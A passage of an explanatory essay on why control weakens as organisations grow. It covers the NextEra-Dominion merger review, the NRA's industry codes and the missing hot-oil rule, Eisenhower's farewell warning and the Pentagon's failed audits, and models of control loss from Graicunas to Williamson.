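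The staff of Virginia's utility commission advised against the merger as first proposed. The companies have since accepted 101 of the 117 proposed conditions and another 13 with changes, according to dpa-AFX's *NextEra, Dominion Strengthen Merger Protections With $5 Bln Virginia Investment* (2026). The remaining disagreements mainly concern ring-fencing, meaning financial barriers that would protect the Virginia utility if another part of the group got into trouble. NextEra also owns a large power business, with some 330 projects across the country, whose prices regulators do not set. Section 11 dealt with this kind of risk by splitting groups up. Ring-fencing lets the group stay together, but it works only if regulators keep checking that the barriers hold.

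The Justice Department closed its investigation of the merger in November, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *DOJ Ends Probe Into NextEra-Dominion Energy Merger*. Several other approvals were still outstanding on 1 December, and S&P Global's *Understanding the NextEra-Dominion merger* (2026) describes Virginia's approval as the most critical. The state's commission has until 11 January 2027 to decide.

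## Big government: the National Recovery Administration, 1933–1935

Two years before the Holding Company Act, President Franklin Roosevelt's administration tried nearly the opposite policy on the rest of American industry. The National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933 encouraged competing firms to agree on common rules, and a new agency, the National Recovery Administration (NRA), supervised the agreements. Critics of bigness had complained mostly about companies, but Brandeis and others now made the same complaint about the federal government, which was trying to oversee hundreds of industries at once.

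### How an industry got its code

The Act let a trade association draft a "code of fair competition" for its industry and apply to the president for approval. He could approve the code if he found that the association truly represented the industry and that the code would not promote monopoly or oppress small firms. The code then bound every firm in the industry, including those that had opposed it. A firm that broke the code in interstate trade committed a crime and faced a fine of up to $500 for each day the violation continued. The Act's text appears in *Memorandum for the Respondents*, a brief by the government's lawyers, Biggs, Stephens, McFarland and colleagues (1934).

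In return, firms that complied were safe from antitrust prosecution, as Encyclopedia.com's *Codes of Fair Competition* explains. Much of what Elbert Gary of US Steel had arranged with competitors over dinner could now be done openly and with the force of law. The first code, for cotton textiles, set a forty-hour week and a minimum weekly wage of $12 in the South and $13 in the North. It banned child labour and limited how many hours a mill could run its machines. Many codes also made firms publish their prices and stick to them. This made the government's own purchases expensive, and in June 1934 Roosevelt allowed firms to bid up to 15 per cent below their published prices on public contracts.

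Other industries were drafting their own codes before the government had dealt with the cotton code. Time reported that makers of steel, macaroni, string and broom handles were working on theirs, and that many drafts were kept from the public until the industry had agreed. The National Recovery Administration's *Codes of Fair Competition* (1934), the official collection, shows that Roosevelt approved 53 codes in the thirty days to 10 November 1933. The agency added another 42 in the first sixteen days of February 1934, and by November 1934 the numbering had reached 531. Some tiny industries had their own codes, including witch hazel, pecan shelling, hair cloth, rolling steel doors, and dry and polishing mops.

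Besides the codes, the agency issued 2,998 administrative orders in its first year and scattered further regulations among 5,991 press releases (Griswold, 1934, *Government in Ignorance of the Law*). Griswold cited an estimate that the codes, orders and regulations together came to more than 10,000 pages of "law", probably more than all the statutes in the United States Code. No official publication collected them. Even a lawyer who knew every statute could be mistaken about the law, because presidential orders sometimes overrode statutes. For example, the law creating the United States Shipping Board was still on the books after Roosevelt had abolished the board by order.

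Firms also lost track of the codes. The chairman of a New York bar committee told Time that hundreds of businessmen had obeyed every code they thought applied to them, then discovered that they were breaking others they had never looked at.

### The clause that went missing

The most embarrassing mistake concerned oil. New fields in Texas had flooded the market, and states limited how much each well could produce. Oil pumped beyond the limit was called hot oil. Under the petroleum code, a federal agency estimated national demand and divided it among the states, which then set quotas for individual wells. One paragraph of the code made it an offence to exceed a quota.

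On 13 September 1933 Roosevelt signed an order that amended several parts of the code. The order restated the section on quotas with a few words added, but left out the paragraph that made exceeding a quota an offence. Biggs and colleagues later told the Supreme Court that the omission was accidental. Officials and the trade press circulated copies that still contained the paragraph, and nobody seems to have noticed the omission for about a year.

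Four oilmen went to jail for breaking the missing rule. A trial court held the rule unconstitutional, and the government prepared to appeal, but it dropped the case when it found that the rule did not exist. Other Texas producers had sued to stop officials from enforcing the rule. A district judge ruled for them and an appeals court ruled against them, both assuming that the rule was law. Roosevelt restored it in September 1934. In the Supreme Court's opinion in *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* (1935), Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the companies, the prosecutors and the courts had been "alike ignorant of the alteration" and that the dispute had been over "a provision which did not exist".

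At the hearing that December, Brandeis asked Assistant Attorney General Harold Stephens whether there was any way to learn what these orders contained when the government issued them. Stephens thought it would be "rather difficult". Another justice asked how many orders and codes there had been, and Stephens guessed several hundred. Time counted 10,269 administrative orders from the NRA in 1934 alone. The oil companies' lawyer said that the only true copy of the code he had ever seen was in a federal agent's hip pocket.

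This episode is better evidence of lost understanding than the New Haven Railroad or Insull's companies provide. People at the New Haven had burned the books, and Insull may have known more than outsiders supposed. In this case the officials in charge, the courts that oversaw them and the companies that had to obey were all wrong about the same rule, and none of them had anything to gain from the mistake. But the rule was simple, and anyone who read an accurate copy of the code could have understood it or seen that it was gone.

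Griswold proposed a fairly easy remedy, an official publication containing every regulation. Brandeis was among those who had privately pressed for something similar. An earlier proposal had failed because opponents said it would put the government into the newspaper business. Congress passed the Federal Register Act in July 1935, and the first issue of the Register appeared the following March. ACUS's *Federal Register Act* reports that before then, people sometimes could not find out which rules had the force of law. The Act made the rules much easier to find but did not reduce their number. Some officials had worried that they would not have enough material for a daily publication. History News Network's *The Federal Register Turns 70* reports that the Register filled 1,500 pages in its first six months and 75,675 in 2004.

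### The Court ends the codes

In the Panama case, the Court set aside the dispute over the missing paragraph and ruled, by eight votes to one, on a different part of the Recovery Act, which let the president ban shipments of hot oil between states. It struck this part down because Congress had not said when or why he should use the power. The government argued that he could look to the Act's general aims, but these included making the fullest use of industry's capacity, avoiding undue limits on production, and conserving natural resources. A president could have used these aims to justify either banning hot oil or allowing it.

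The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the codes on 27 May 1935, in *Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*. The Schechter brothers, who ran kosher slaughterhouses in Brooklyn, had been convicted of breaking the local poultry code by, among other things, selling an unfit chicken and letting customers choose individual birds. The justices held that Congress had handed its lawmaking power to the president, and that the brothers' business was too local for Congress to regulate under its power over trade between the states. The Recovery Act was due to expire less than three weeks later unless Congress renewed it.

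Brandeis joined both decisions. After the ruling in Schechter, he called Thomas Corcoran, one of Roosevelt's advisers, to the justices' robing room. According to VPM's *Chapter 17* (2010), his message to the president was that Roosevelt had been "living in a fool's paradise". Crane's *How Much Brandeis Do the Neo-Brandeisians Want?* quotes him as adding that "we're not going to let this government centralize everything". Roosevelt, surprised to have lost his support, asked what had happened to "old Isaiah", his circle's nickname for Brandeis.

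He had less reason to be surprised than he thought, because Brandeis had been saying much the same in private since 1933. That November Brandeis wrote to his daughter that God would have given people more "brains and character" if he had meant them to build on a large scale. A few weeks later he told his former law clerk Harry Shulman that the federal government, like corporations, must not become too big. *Brandeis on Democracy* (Strum, 1995) prints both the letter and a memorandum of the conversation.

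He then described his own ambitious plan for recovery. The post office would accept deposits of any size and offer checking accounts, so that people no longer depended on bankers. Federal taxes would split up the banks, stop anyone from acquiring or passing on more than about $1 million, and limit the size of corporations, including existing ones. He had once expected fair competition to shrink oversized companies without a limit on size.

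The plan looks inconsistent, since a post office that held the whole country's savings would have been a giant bank. But Brandeis preferred taxes to codes because officials could administer them with less knowledge. They would need to know only a company's size to tax it, but would have to understand the mop industry to approve a code for it. Brandeis wanted Washington to use taxes to guide the states and leave most of the governing to them.

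### The planners' reply

Roosevelt answered the Court four days after *Schechter*, at a press conference that lasted an hour and a half. He complained that the justices had returned the country to a "horse-and-buggy definition of interstate commerce". He argued that the ruling had taken away powers that every other national government had (Leuchtenburg, 1966, *The Origins of Franklin D. Roosevelt's "Court-Packing" Plan*). That July, he wrote to a Florida judge that he did not want to take away the rights of the states, but that many modern problems needed federal action.

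If Massachusetts forbids a shirt factory to pay less than $13 a week, the owner can move to a state that allows $8. Other states then have a reason to keep their own minimums low, even if most of their voters would like a higher one. Brandeis's Florida dissent had described the same competition between states over corporation law, so his own account supports the planners. No state could control a company that was able to leave, or end a national depression alone.

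Some of Roosevelt's advisers went further. The economist Rexford Tugwell thought that large firms were permanent and that competition between them wasted resources, so the government should coordinate what they produced. Adolf Berle, whose study with Means had described the giant companies, was also in this group. Historians often contrast these planners with Brandeis's followers in the government, but Wang argues that the standard account exaggerates how committed those followers were to antitrust.

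The planners were right that some problems need national rules, but that didn't mean Washington had to approve a separate set for every industry. Six weeks after the Panama decision, Congress passed the Connally Hot Oil Act. The act itself defined which oil was illegal, mainly oil produced beyond state limits. It dealt with hot oil nationally without a code or a new plan for the industry.

### Lippmann and Hayek on what a planner can know

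The journalist Walter Lippmann had favoured expert government as a young man and supported some of Roosevelt's early measures. He turned against planning in *The Good Society* (1937), where he argued that no mind can comprehend the society a planner would have to direct. Lippmann pointed out that even a planner's breakfast depends on farmers, shippers and grocers whose work the planner could not describe in detail. The planner can make a simplified picture of society, as everyone does, but if he governs by it, he will give orders about people and circumstances it leaves out.

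This is Brandeis's argument from human limits applied to a whole country. A critic could answer that planners have statisticians and reports to help them, just as the head of a large company does.

The economist Friedrich Hayek answered this objection in his essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), which examines whether AI changes his conclusion, he was responding mainly to the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner. Lange and Lerner had argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. Hayek thought the board could never get the information, because much of it is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which ship is about to sail half empty. The people who have this knowledge may be unable to put it into a report, and the ship would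 have left before a report reached the board.

Hayek thought that prices solve this problem, and he used tin as his example. If tin becomes scarcer because a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for it, its users learn from the higher price that tin is now more valuable elsewhere. They don't need to know why it became scarcer.

In an invented example, tin costs 50 cents a pound. A canning company could save 1,000 pounds a year by spending $550 on a thinner coating for its cans, but the tin is worth only $500, so it doesn't switch. A toymaker could also save 1,000 pounds, but only by spending $900. Then a mine closes and the price rises to 60 cents, which makes 1,000 pounds worth $600. The canner switches to the thinner coating, and the toymaker changes nothing. The firm that can save tin at the lower cost has done so, although neither firm has heard about the mine and no official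 has compared their costs. The effects then spread to whatever the canner uses instead of tin, and to other users of that material.

Lange replied, reasonably, that his board would also use prices, raising them when goods ran short and lowering them when goods piled up. It could find the right price by trial and error, without knowing why the canner wanted tin. But a board has to notice each shortage before it can act, and it has to set one price for goods that differ in quality, place and date. Many NRA codes had a similar weakness, because a firm that had to keep to its published price was slower to adjust that price to what it had just learned.

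But the hot oil case shows that prices can also be a poor guide. Several owners might drill into one underground pool, and each could pump out oil that the others left in the ground. A high price encouraged each of them to pump as fast as possible, even if this wasted oil that all of them could have sold later. They needed a limit on production, and Texas could set one without planning the rest of the economy. The Depression was a harder case for Hayek because prices fell for years and millions of people still could not find work.

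Hayek and Brandeis both thought that one person can understand very little. Brandeis concluded that institutions should be small enough for people to govern, while Hayek was content with an economy that nobody understood, as long as people could respond to prices. His argument against central planning also applies inside a giant company, where managers give orders much as planners do, but he could expect a company that gave bad orders to lose business to competitors.

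This would not have satisfied Brandeis, because a shopkeeper ruined by a change in prices has no more say in it than one ruined by an official. Lippmann was closer to Brandeis on this point. He blamed the concentration of industry largely on the privileges that states gave to corporations, and wanted to change those privileges by law.

### Why the agency failed

The NRA was already unpopular when the Court ended the codes. Time had reported a widespread belief that it had failed by its own sponsors' standards. According to Leuchtenburg, Roosevelt still believed in it and later tried to revive it, but he saw that its opponents outnumbered its supporters.

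The economic theory was at least partly to blame. The agency's supporters thought that falling wages and prices were prolonging the Depression, so they tried to raise both. But if a worker's pay rises from $15 to $18 a week while the price of everything he buys rises by a fifth, he can buy no more than before. And if firms keep prices up by producing less, they need fewer workers. The economists Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian argued in 2004 that policies of this kind considerably slowed the recovery. Gauti Eggertsson disagreed in 2012, arguing that when interest rates are close to zero and people expect prices to keep falling, a policy that makes them expect higher prices can encourage spending. Few economists would defend the codes as a way to run industry in ordinary times.

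Woodrow Wilson had warned that giant companies would capture the officials who supervised them, and the Act gave industry influence from the start by letting trade associations write the first drafts of its industry codes. According to Encyclopedia.com, some of them used the codes to restrict legitimate competition. Hayek's argument helps explain why officials found this hard to prevent. When officials had to judge whether a rule about mops was fair, for example, the people who knew most about the product were the ones requesting the rule.

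Haste made their work worse. At more than two codes a day, nobody could have looked closely at whether each one would hurt small firms. Haste probably also explains the missing oil paragraph, since Roosevelt signed the amendments less than a month after approving the code. But even a body as small as a town council could lose a paragraph this way, and the federal government later published far more rules without losing track of them so badly.

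The agency's size therefore only weakly explains its failure. The variety of its work explains it better, as was also true of the New Haven. The NRA took on hundreds of industries, which had even less in common than the New Haven's trolleys and steamships. With more time, its officials could have checked the drafts, but they would still have had to learn each trade from the people they were supposed to supervise.

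## The US Defense Department: Eisenhower's warning and the failed audits

The NRA lasted less than two years, but the military establishment the United States built for the Second World War and the Cold War became permanent. In 1961 President Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, warned that this establishment might gain too much influence over elected leaders. The Defense Department, which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025, now spends more than $1 trillion a year, almost half of the federal spending that Congress sets annually. Auditors have tested every year since 2018 whether the department can account for its money and property, and it has failed each time.

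### The farewell address

Eisenhower gave the warning on television on 17 January 1961, three days before he left office. The full text appears in the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*. He said that the country had no arms industry before the Second World War because civilian manufacturers could make weapons when needed. He expected the conflict with communism to last indefinitely, and thought American arms had to be "ready for instant action" so that nobody would risk an attack. The country could no longer improvise, he said, so it had created a permanent arms industry. The defence establishment itself employed 3.5 million people, and military spending exceeded the net income of all American corporations.

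Eisenhower accepted that all this was necessary, but he worried about the combination of a huge military and a large arms industry. This combination was new to the United States, and its influence reached every city and every federal office. He said the government had to guard against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought, by the military-industrial complex".

Eisenhower did not explain how influence could be unsought, but a hypothetical bomber factory with 5,000 workers shows how it might happen. The air force wants the bomber, the workers want their jobs and the mayor wants the taxes. The local congressman votes for the bomber even if he doubts that the country needs it, and other members with factories in their districts support him because they will want his vote later. Together, these interests create pressure to buy the bomber without anyone having to plot. Before 1941,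 that pressure would have faded when a war ended and the factory went back to making ploughs, but a permanent arms industry keeps it up in peacetime.

His second warning was about science. Research had become so expensive that teams of scientists had overtaken the lone inventor, and the federal government paid for a growing share of the work. Eisenhower feared that government money would come to dominate the universities, and also that public policy might become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite". A president who cannot judge whether a missile will work has to ask people who can, and many of them earn their living from missiles. The NRA's officials had a similar problem when they had to ask the mop industry whether its own rules were fair.

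Eaton's (1961) wire report that night, *Eisenhower cautions against 'Military-Industrial Complex' in farewell address*, combined the two warnings into one about a "military-scientific industrial elite". But the arms industry can gain influence through jobs and votes, while scientists gain it because few other people can check their advice. So Congress would still depend on the scientists even if it stopped caring about factory jobs.

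Eisenhower's remedy was vague. He relied on statesmen to balance these forces and on "an alert and knowledgeable citizenry", though citizens could not know much about secret weapons. An editor's introduction to Eisenhower's *Farewell Address (1961)* adds that he overlooked how much his own administration's nuclear policy had built up the complex. But the National Archives credits him with slowing the growth of military spending despite pressure to buy more weapons. The services and the industry still grew a great deal in the 1950s. Few later presidents have had his authority to argue with generals.

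### What an audit checks

Auditors test whether an organisation's accounts give a fair picture of what it owns, owes and spends. They don't judge whether it needed what it bought. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that auditors take samples because they cannot check every transaction. If the department's accounts list 10,000 engines, auditors might choose 200 from the list and look for them in the warehouse. They might also choose 200 engines in the warehouse and check that they are on the list.

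The auditors can then reach one of four results. A clean opinion means the accounts are fair in every respect that could affect a reader's decisions. A qualified opinion means they are fair apart from a named problem, and an adverse opinion means they are not fair. A disclaimer means the auditors could not get enough evidence to form an opinion. The Defense Department's failures have all been disclaimers, which do not show that anybody stole or wasted money.

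A 1994 law required large federal agencies to produce audited accounts starting in fiscal 1996. But in 2001 Congress limited how much work auditors could do on accounts that the Defense Department considered unreliable, and it kept that limit until 2017. The department had its first full audit in fiscal 2018, according to *DOD Financial Management* (Khan, 2026), testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

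The department received a disclaimer that year and in each of the eight years since. It is the only one of the 24 major federal agencies that has never had a clean opinion. Some of its components, which prepare their own accounts, have passed their audits. Six of 24 components passed in 2018 and eight in 2021, according to Breaking Defense's *As most military agencies fail annual audit, comptroller claims 'steady progress'*. Eleven passed in both 2024 and 2025.

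The latest audit result came on 16 November 2026 and covered $4.9 trillion in assets and $5.2 trillion in liabilities. Jules Hurst, the department's chief financial officer, told Reuters that 14 of 25 components had passed and that most of the department's assets now had clean opinions (Arab News, *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organizing finances*). His account was premature, since UA.News' *Pentagon fails audit for ninth consecutive year* reports 12 clean opinions so far, with four more expected by February. The department's own announcement said that its figure of 56 per cent of assets included opinions that auditors had not yet issued (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Says Clean Audit Opinions Will Cover Majority of Its Assets*, 2026).

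### What the auditors found

The most detailed account of the problems is *The FY 2025 DoW Financial Statement Audit Explained* (2026), by the department's inspector general (DoW OIG). It lists 26 material weaknesses, meaning flaws in the department's checks that could let a serious error go unnoticed. Ten concern management and the tracking of property, ten concern accounting, and six concern computer systems.

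The F-35 fighter programme has one of the worst problems accounting for property. The department left a worldwide pool of spare parts for the aircraft out of its accounts. Noury (2025), in *Pentagon fails financial audit for 8th year in a row*, quotes the auditors' finding that the department had no reliable data on whether the parts existed or what they were worth.

In the accounting category, the department changed its books by more than $859 billion in the second half of fiscal 2025 without proper supporting documents. This does not mean that $859 billion disappeared. If the army's books show that it owes the navy $10 million and the navy's books show $12 million, a clerk may change one figure to match the other. No money moves, but if the clerk keeps no record of the reason, nobody can later tell which figure was right.

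The department's computer systems make such mismatches more likely. It had 297 major financial systems, many of them redundant or built for a single purpose, and some of its software is 50 years old. It plans to retire at least 52 of the systems.

Auditors also keep finding the same faults. They issued 2,485 findings in 2025, and 1,911 of them repeated findings from earlier years. They had first raised 622 of these repeat findings in 2018 and repeated them every year since. The department had set no date for fixing 929 findings.

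Some of these problems affected military work as well as the accounts. Between 2019 and 2023 the department's components found more than $16 billion of property that they had not been tracking. Khan also cites the department's comptroller, who said in 2019 that the audit had led the supply agency to fill about 59,000 overdue orders, worth $287 million. Military units had presumably been waiting for parts that the department already owned.

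### How the Marine Corps passed

In fiscal 2023 the Marine Corps became the first military service to receive a clean audit opinion, and it has now received one three years in a row. It had moved to a newer accounting system in 2021 and then went through a single two-year audit, which gave it more time to correct its records. The auditors could not rely on those records, so they did much of the checking by hand. They made more than 70 site visits and tested about 26 million assets, including weapons and ammunition.

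This shows that a military service can produce accurate accounts with enough effort, but not that its ordinary systems can produce them, since the Marine Corps still has seven material weaknesses. The Marine Corps also holds only just over 1 per cent of the department's assets. At the same ratio of site visits to assets, the whole department would need roughly 7,000 visits, although this overstates the work because some assets, such as pension funds, don't need to be physically counted.

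The department now plans to use the same method on a much larger scale, because the law requires a clean opinion by 31 December 2028. Until recently its auditors mainly tested whether its procedures were reliable. They will now check the largest balances directly against documents and physical counts. Vincent (2026), in *Major changes to Pentagon's financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform*, reports that the plan depends on a central data system. The department is also using AI tools to match records. Hurst calls passing the audit "ultimately a time problem", because AI lets auditors test more data.

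Khan objects that the department could pass in 2028 without repairing the procedures that caused the failures. It would then have to repeat the enormous count every year or risk losing the clean opinion. An official summary from DoW OIG (2026) gives the department's goal as "Passing the audit, not perfection." That is a sensible way to meet a deadline, but it will make a clean opinion weaker evidence that the department can keep track of itself day to day.

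### Too complex to understand, or badly kept books

The audits give critics of bigness some of their best evidence. The department has reorganised its finances repeatedly since 1991, when it set up a central accounting service, and it still cannot produce a complete list of its transactions. Its leaders lack this information as much as Congress does, and unlike the managers of the New Haven Railroad, they have little to gain from confused records of spare parts.

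In *Written Statement for the Record*, Harker (2026), the department's deputy chief financial officer, blames the failed audits on old systems and the many separate offices that spend the department's money. The inspector general calls the computer systems "extremely and unnecessarily complex". The word "unnecessarily" supports Harker, since the 297 systems result from past decisions, some of which the department can reverse. Harker also recalls that the Department of Homeland Security went through ten audits before it passed, so nine failures do not prove that the task is impossible. NASA, which is much smaller but also buys very complicated machines, has just received its sixteenth clean opinion in a row.

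Weak incentives probably explain much of the delay. For most of the years between 2001 and 2017, the department could avoid a full audit by admitting that its accounts were unreliable. Components can now by law lose 1.5 per cent of certain unspent funds, but the Congressional Research Service describes this as a penalty for not having an independent audit, so a component could have one, fail it and keep the money. Harker says that passing is now a condition of employment for the department's leaders. If this speeds up progress, it will suggest that earlier leaders could have done more.

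Size in dollars explains little about which parts of the department pass their audits. The Military Retirement Fund is enormous but passes regularly, because it mostly holds government securities and pays pensions under fixed rules. The army and the air force fail because they own millions of different things in thousands of places and record them in systems that often don't match. The New Haven and the NRA also seem to have had more trouble with the variety of their work than with the amount of it. Better systems could make the department's property much easier to count, but even then no single person would understand all of it.

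### Whether elected leaders can control what they cannot audit

Even without reliable accounts, Congress can cancel a bomber, limit the number of troops or refuse to confirm a secretary of defense. But it has much more trouble deciding how much money the department needs. If a squadron has no spare parts, Congress may fund more when another base already has the parts but hasn't recorded them.

The owner of a refinery can judge his manager by the profits, but an army's most important results appear only in war. Congress therefore has to rely more on what the department reports about itself, and the audits show that many of those reports are unreliable.

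Truthdig's *Pentagon Fails 9th Straight Audit, Can't Account for $2 Trillion*, an opinion piece, argues that the department should get no more money until it can show where the existing money went. The headline overstates the problem, because assets without a clean audit opinion are not necessarily missing. A budget freeze would give the department a strong reason to improve, but it might hurt soldiers before it hurt anyone responsible for the accounts. The president has instead asked for $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027, an increase of 44 per cent.

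Eisenhower might have seen the request as a sign of the influence he warned about. But members of Congress could also support it because they think the country is in danger and the accounts can wait. A clean audit opinion would not show which explanation is true, since an arms industry with perfect accounts could still persuade Congress to buy bombers the country did not need.

Control is also weak inside the department. The comptroller sets its financial policies, but the secretaries of the army, navy and air force report directly to the secretary of defense. On 30 November 2026 the GAO reported that it had found no document giving the comptroller power to make them comply, according to IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Urged To Grant Fraud Crackdown Powers*. The GAO asked the secretary, Pete Hegseth, to give financial overseers "unambiguous authority", which would not require shrinking the department.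 The department partly agreed.

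## Why control weakens as organisations grow: the models and the evidence

Brandeis argued from experience that a company could outgrow the judgement of the few people who ran it. From the 1930s, management writers and economists tried to develop this argument into a theory. The most influential result was a 1967 model by the economist Oliver Williamson, in which part of the leader's intentions is lost at each layer of management, an effect economists call control loss. The models give good reasons to expect control to weaken with size, but they don't establish how large an organisation can grow before this matters much.

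### Counting relationships

The span of control is the number of subordinates who report directly to one manager. Armies had long kept it small. The British general Sir Ian Hamilton wrote in 1921 that the average brain could handle three to six other brains. He described a politician in charge of munitions who nearly died of overwork because seventeen subordinates had direct access to him.

The management consultant V. A. Graicunas (1937), in *Relationship in Organization*, a reprint of a 1933 paper, argued that managers judge their burden by the number of their subordinates when they should count relationships. Suppose Tom supervises Dick and Harry. He deals with each of them alone, which makes two relationships. He also deals with them as a pair, which Graicunas counted as two more because each behaves differently when the other is present. Dick's opinion of Harry and Harry's opinion of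 Dick also affect any job they share, so two subordinates create six relationships in all.

With n subordinates, there are n direct relationships and n(n − 1) opinions of one subordinate about another. Each subordinate can also appear in 2^(n−1) − 1 groups with at least one colleague. The total is:

n(2^(n−1) + n − 1)

Graicunas's formula gives 44 relationships for a manager with four subordinates, 100 for five, 222 for six and 24,708 for twelve. He concluded that a manager should supervise five people at most, and probably four, unless their work was routine.

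The formula greatly overstates the burden because it counts every relationship that could exist. Twelve subordinates can form 4,083 different groups, and a manager who met one group every working day would need about sixteen years to meet them all. Graicunas also counted a group of five people five times, once for each member. When he counted each group and each pair once, the totals for five and six subordinates fell to 41 and 78. He also gave every relationship the same weight, although a head of sales may talk to the head of finance daily and to the head of research twice a year.

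He recognised part of the problem. A British general commanding a division in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them led infantry brigades that had no regular dealings with one another. He sensibly argued that supervision gets harder when subordinates' jobs depend on each other, but this is a weaker claim than a limit of five subordinates.

When each manager supervises fewer people, an organisation needs more levels of managers, and each question passes through more of them. A firm with 4,096 workers needs four levels if each manager supervises eight people, but six if each supervises four. Herbert Simon's *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946) compared rules such as limiting how many people a manager supervises to proverbs, because each had an equally plausible opposite.

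### The factor a firm cannot multiply

A firm with one factory can build a second just like it, so it isn't obvious why its cost per unit should ever rise as it grows. Writing in 1934, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and Austin Robinson thought the reason was coordination, the work of deciding how all the firm's activities fit together. A firm can hire a second coordinator, but if each coordinates half the business, somebody still has to coordinate the two halves. The firm can therefore multiply everything except coordination, which it has to spread more thinly over a larger business.

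Many people at the time wanted to merge British firms to make them more efficient. Robinson and several other English economists disagreed with one another about industrial policy, but they all rejected the popular view that bigger firms were always more efficient (Cristiano 2015).

Kaldor noticed that this limit on a firm's size depends on change, because coordination is mostly a matter of adjusting to it. If tastes, prices and methods never changed, a firm could settle into a routine that needed hardly any coordination, and the limit would disappear. On this argument, how large a firm can grow depends partly on how often it has to change its plans.

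In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why one big firm did not carry out all production. A carmaker, for example, can make its own tyres or buy them. He reasoned that a firm expands until organising one more transaction itself costs as much as arranging it through the market. He expected the costs of organising, and the losses from mistakes, to rise as a firm's transactions became more varied and more widely spread, and as prices changed more often. The contrast between the New Haven Railroad and Carnegie's steelworks fits this reasoning. But these costs limit growth into new places and new kinds of work more than growth in size alone.

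### How orders and reports change on the way

While Kaldor and Robinson were concerned with the person at the top, the economist Anthony Downs looked at the people between the top and the bottom. *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1964) defines a bureau as an organisation that is so large that its highest-ranking members know fewer than half the others personally, and whose output mostly has no market price. General Motors is therefore not a bureau, though its public relations department might be.

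Downs assumed that officials are at least partly self-interested. Some want promotion, some a quiet life, and some are devoted to a particular policy. They pass on the news that helps them and interpret orders to suit themselves. He argued that these distortions often accumulate from level to level. Suppose an inspector finds 100 faults in a bridge programme, and each of the four officials above him leaves out a fifth of what he hears because it would embarrass his office. The minister learns of only 41 faults, even though nobody has told an outright lie and each official has passed on most of what he knew.

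In *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), Downs turned these ideas into laws. His law of imperfect control is that nobody can fully control a large organisation, and his law of diminishing control is that the leaders' control weakens as the organisation grows. He called them laws, but he supported them with reasoning and examples more than with measurements. His earlier paper also explained how leaders try to keep control. They create duplicate channels of information and bypass the middle levels, which looks wasteful but lets them check what their subordinates tell them. He warned that any attempt to control one complex organisation tends to create another. One of his examples was the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office, which reports to Congress on the Defense Department's accounts.

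Honest people distort messages too. In experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, people passed stories and drawings along a chain. In one, eighteen people each redrew the previous person's picture of an owl, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. Gordon Tullock, an economist who wrote about bureaucracy shortly before Downs, called this kind of distortion "whispering down the lane". According to Econlib's *Inside Leviathan*, he expected errors to grow exponentially with the number of people in the chain. Bartlett's experiments exaggerate the problem for most organisations, since an employee who finds an order strange can usually ask what it means.

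### Williamson's model

In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, Williamson (1967) expressed these losses in a simple formula. He also argued that they would occur even if messages were not garbled, because a chief executive who already works full time can learn about a new part of the firm only by giving up some detail about the old parts.

The model starts with one person at the top of a firm with n levels. Every manager supervises s people, so the second level has s people, the third has s² and the bottom level has s^(n−1). Only the people at the bottom produce anything. Each subordinate carries out a fraction α of what the person above intended. Intentions pass through n − 1 links on their way down, so the fraction that reaches the workers is α^(n−1). Output is proportional to the number of workers multiplied by this fraction:

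s^(n−1) × α^(n−1) = (αs)^(n−1)

Suppose each manager supervises eight people and 90 per cent of intentions survive each step down the hierarchy. A firm with five levels has 4,096 workers at the bottom, who carry out 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent, of what the chief executive wants. A firm with seven levels has 262,144 workers at the bottom, who carry out 53 per cent.

The larger firm still produces far more. Each new level multiplies the number of workers by eight and their effectiveness by 0.9, so output rises by a factor of 7.2. But the wage bill rises by a factor of about eight, which eventually makes growth unprofitable.

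Some invented figures show where the firm should stop growing. A fully effective worker produces goods worth $100,000 a year after the cost of materials. Workers earn $40,000, and each level of managers earns 1.6 times as much as the level below, which brings the total wage bill to about $50,000 per worker. The firm therefore loses money if effectiveness falls below 50 per cent.

| Levels | Workers | Effectiveness | Output, as a number of fully effective workers | Yearly profit |
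|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,096 | 66% | 2,687 | $64 million |
| 6 | 32,768 | 59% | 19,349 | $297 million |
| 7 | 262,144 | 53% | 139,314 | $824 million |
| 8 | 2,097,152 | 48% | 1,003,061 | −$4.6 billion |

Seven levels is the best size. Going from six levels to seven cuts the profit on each worker from about $9,000 to $3,100, but the firm has eight times as many workers, so its total profit rises. At eight levels it loses money on everyone. If c is the wage bill per worker and m is what a fully effective worker produces, calculus gives the best size as the value of n for which:

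α^(n−1) = (c/m) × ln s / ln(αs)

The last fraction is slightly more than 1, so the firm should stop growing a little before the break-even point. In this example the right-hand side is about 0.53, which corresponds to just over seven levels.

Small changes in the quality of communication, α, greatly change the best size. If α rises from 0.90 to 0.91, the best size becomes eight levels and 2.1 million workers, and if it falls to 0.88, six levels and 32,768 workers. This sensitivity is the model's main weakness, because nobody can measure α so precisely, and a small change in it can explain almost any size of firm. At 0.95 the best firm would have 14 levels and about 550 billion workers, far more than the world's population. A real firm would run out of customers long before that, but the model assumes that a firm can sell any amount at the same price.

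α also depends on the span of control, because a manager with four subordinates can explain more to each than a manager with eight. For the firm with 4,096 workers, reducing the span from eight to four increases the number of links from four to six, so effectiveness improves only if α rises from 0.90 to more than 0.93. The firm would also need 1,365 managers instead of 585.

### Whether errors have to accumulate

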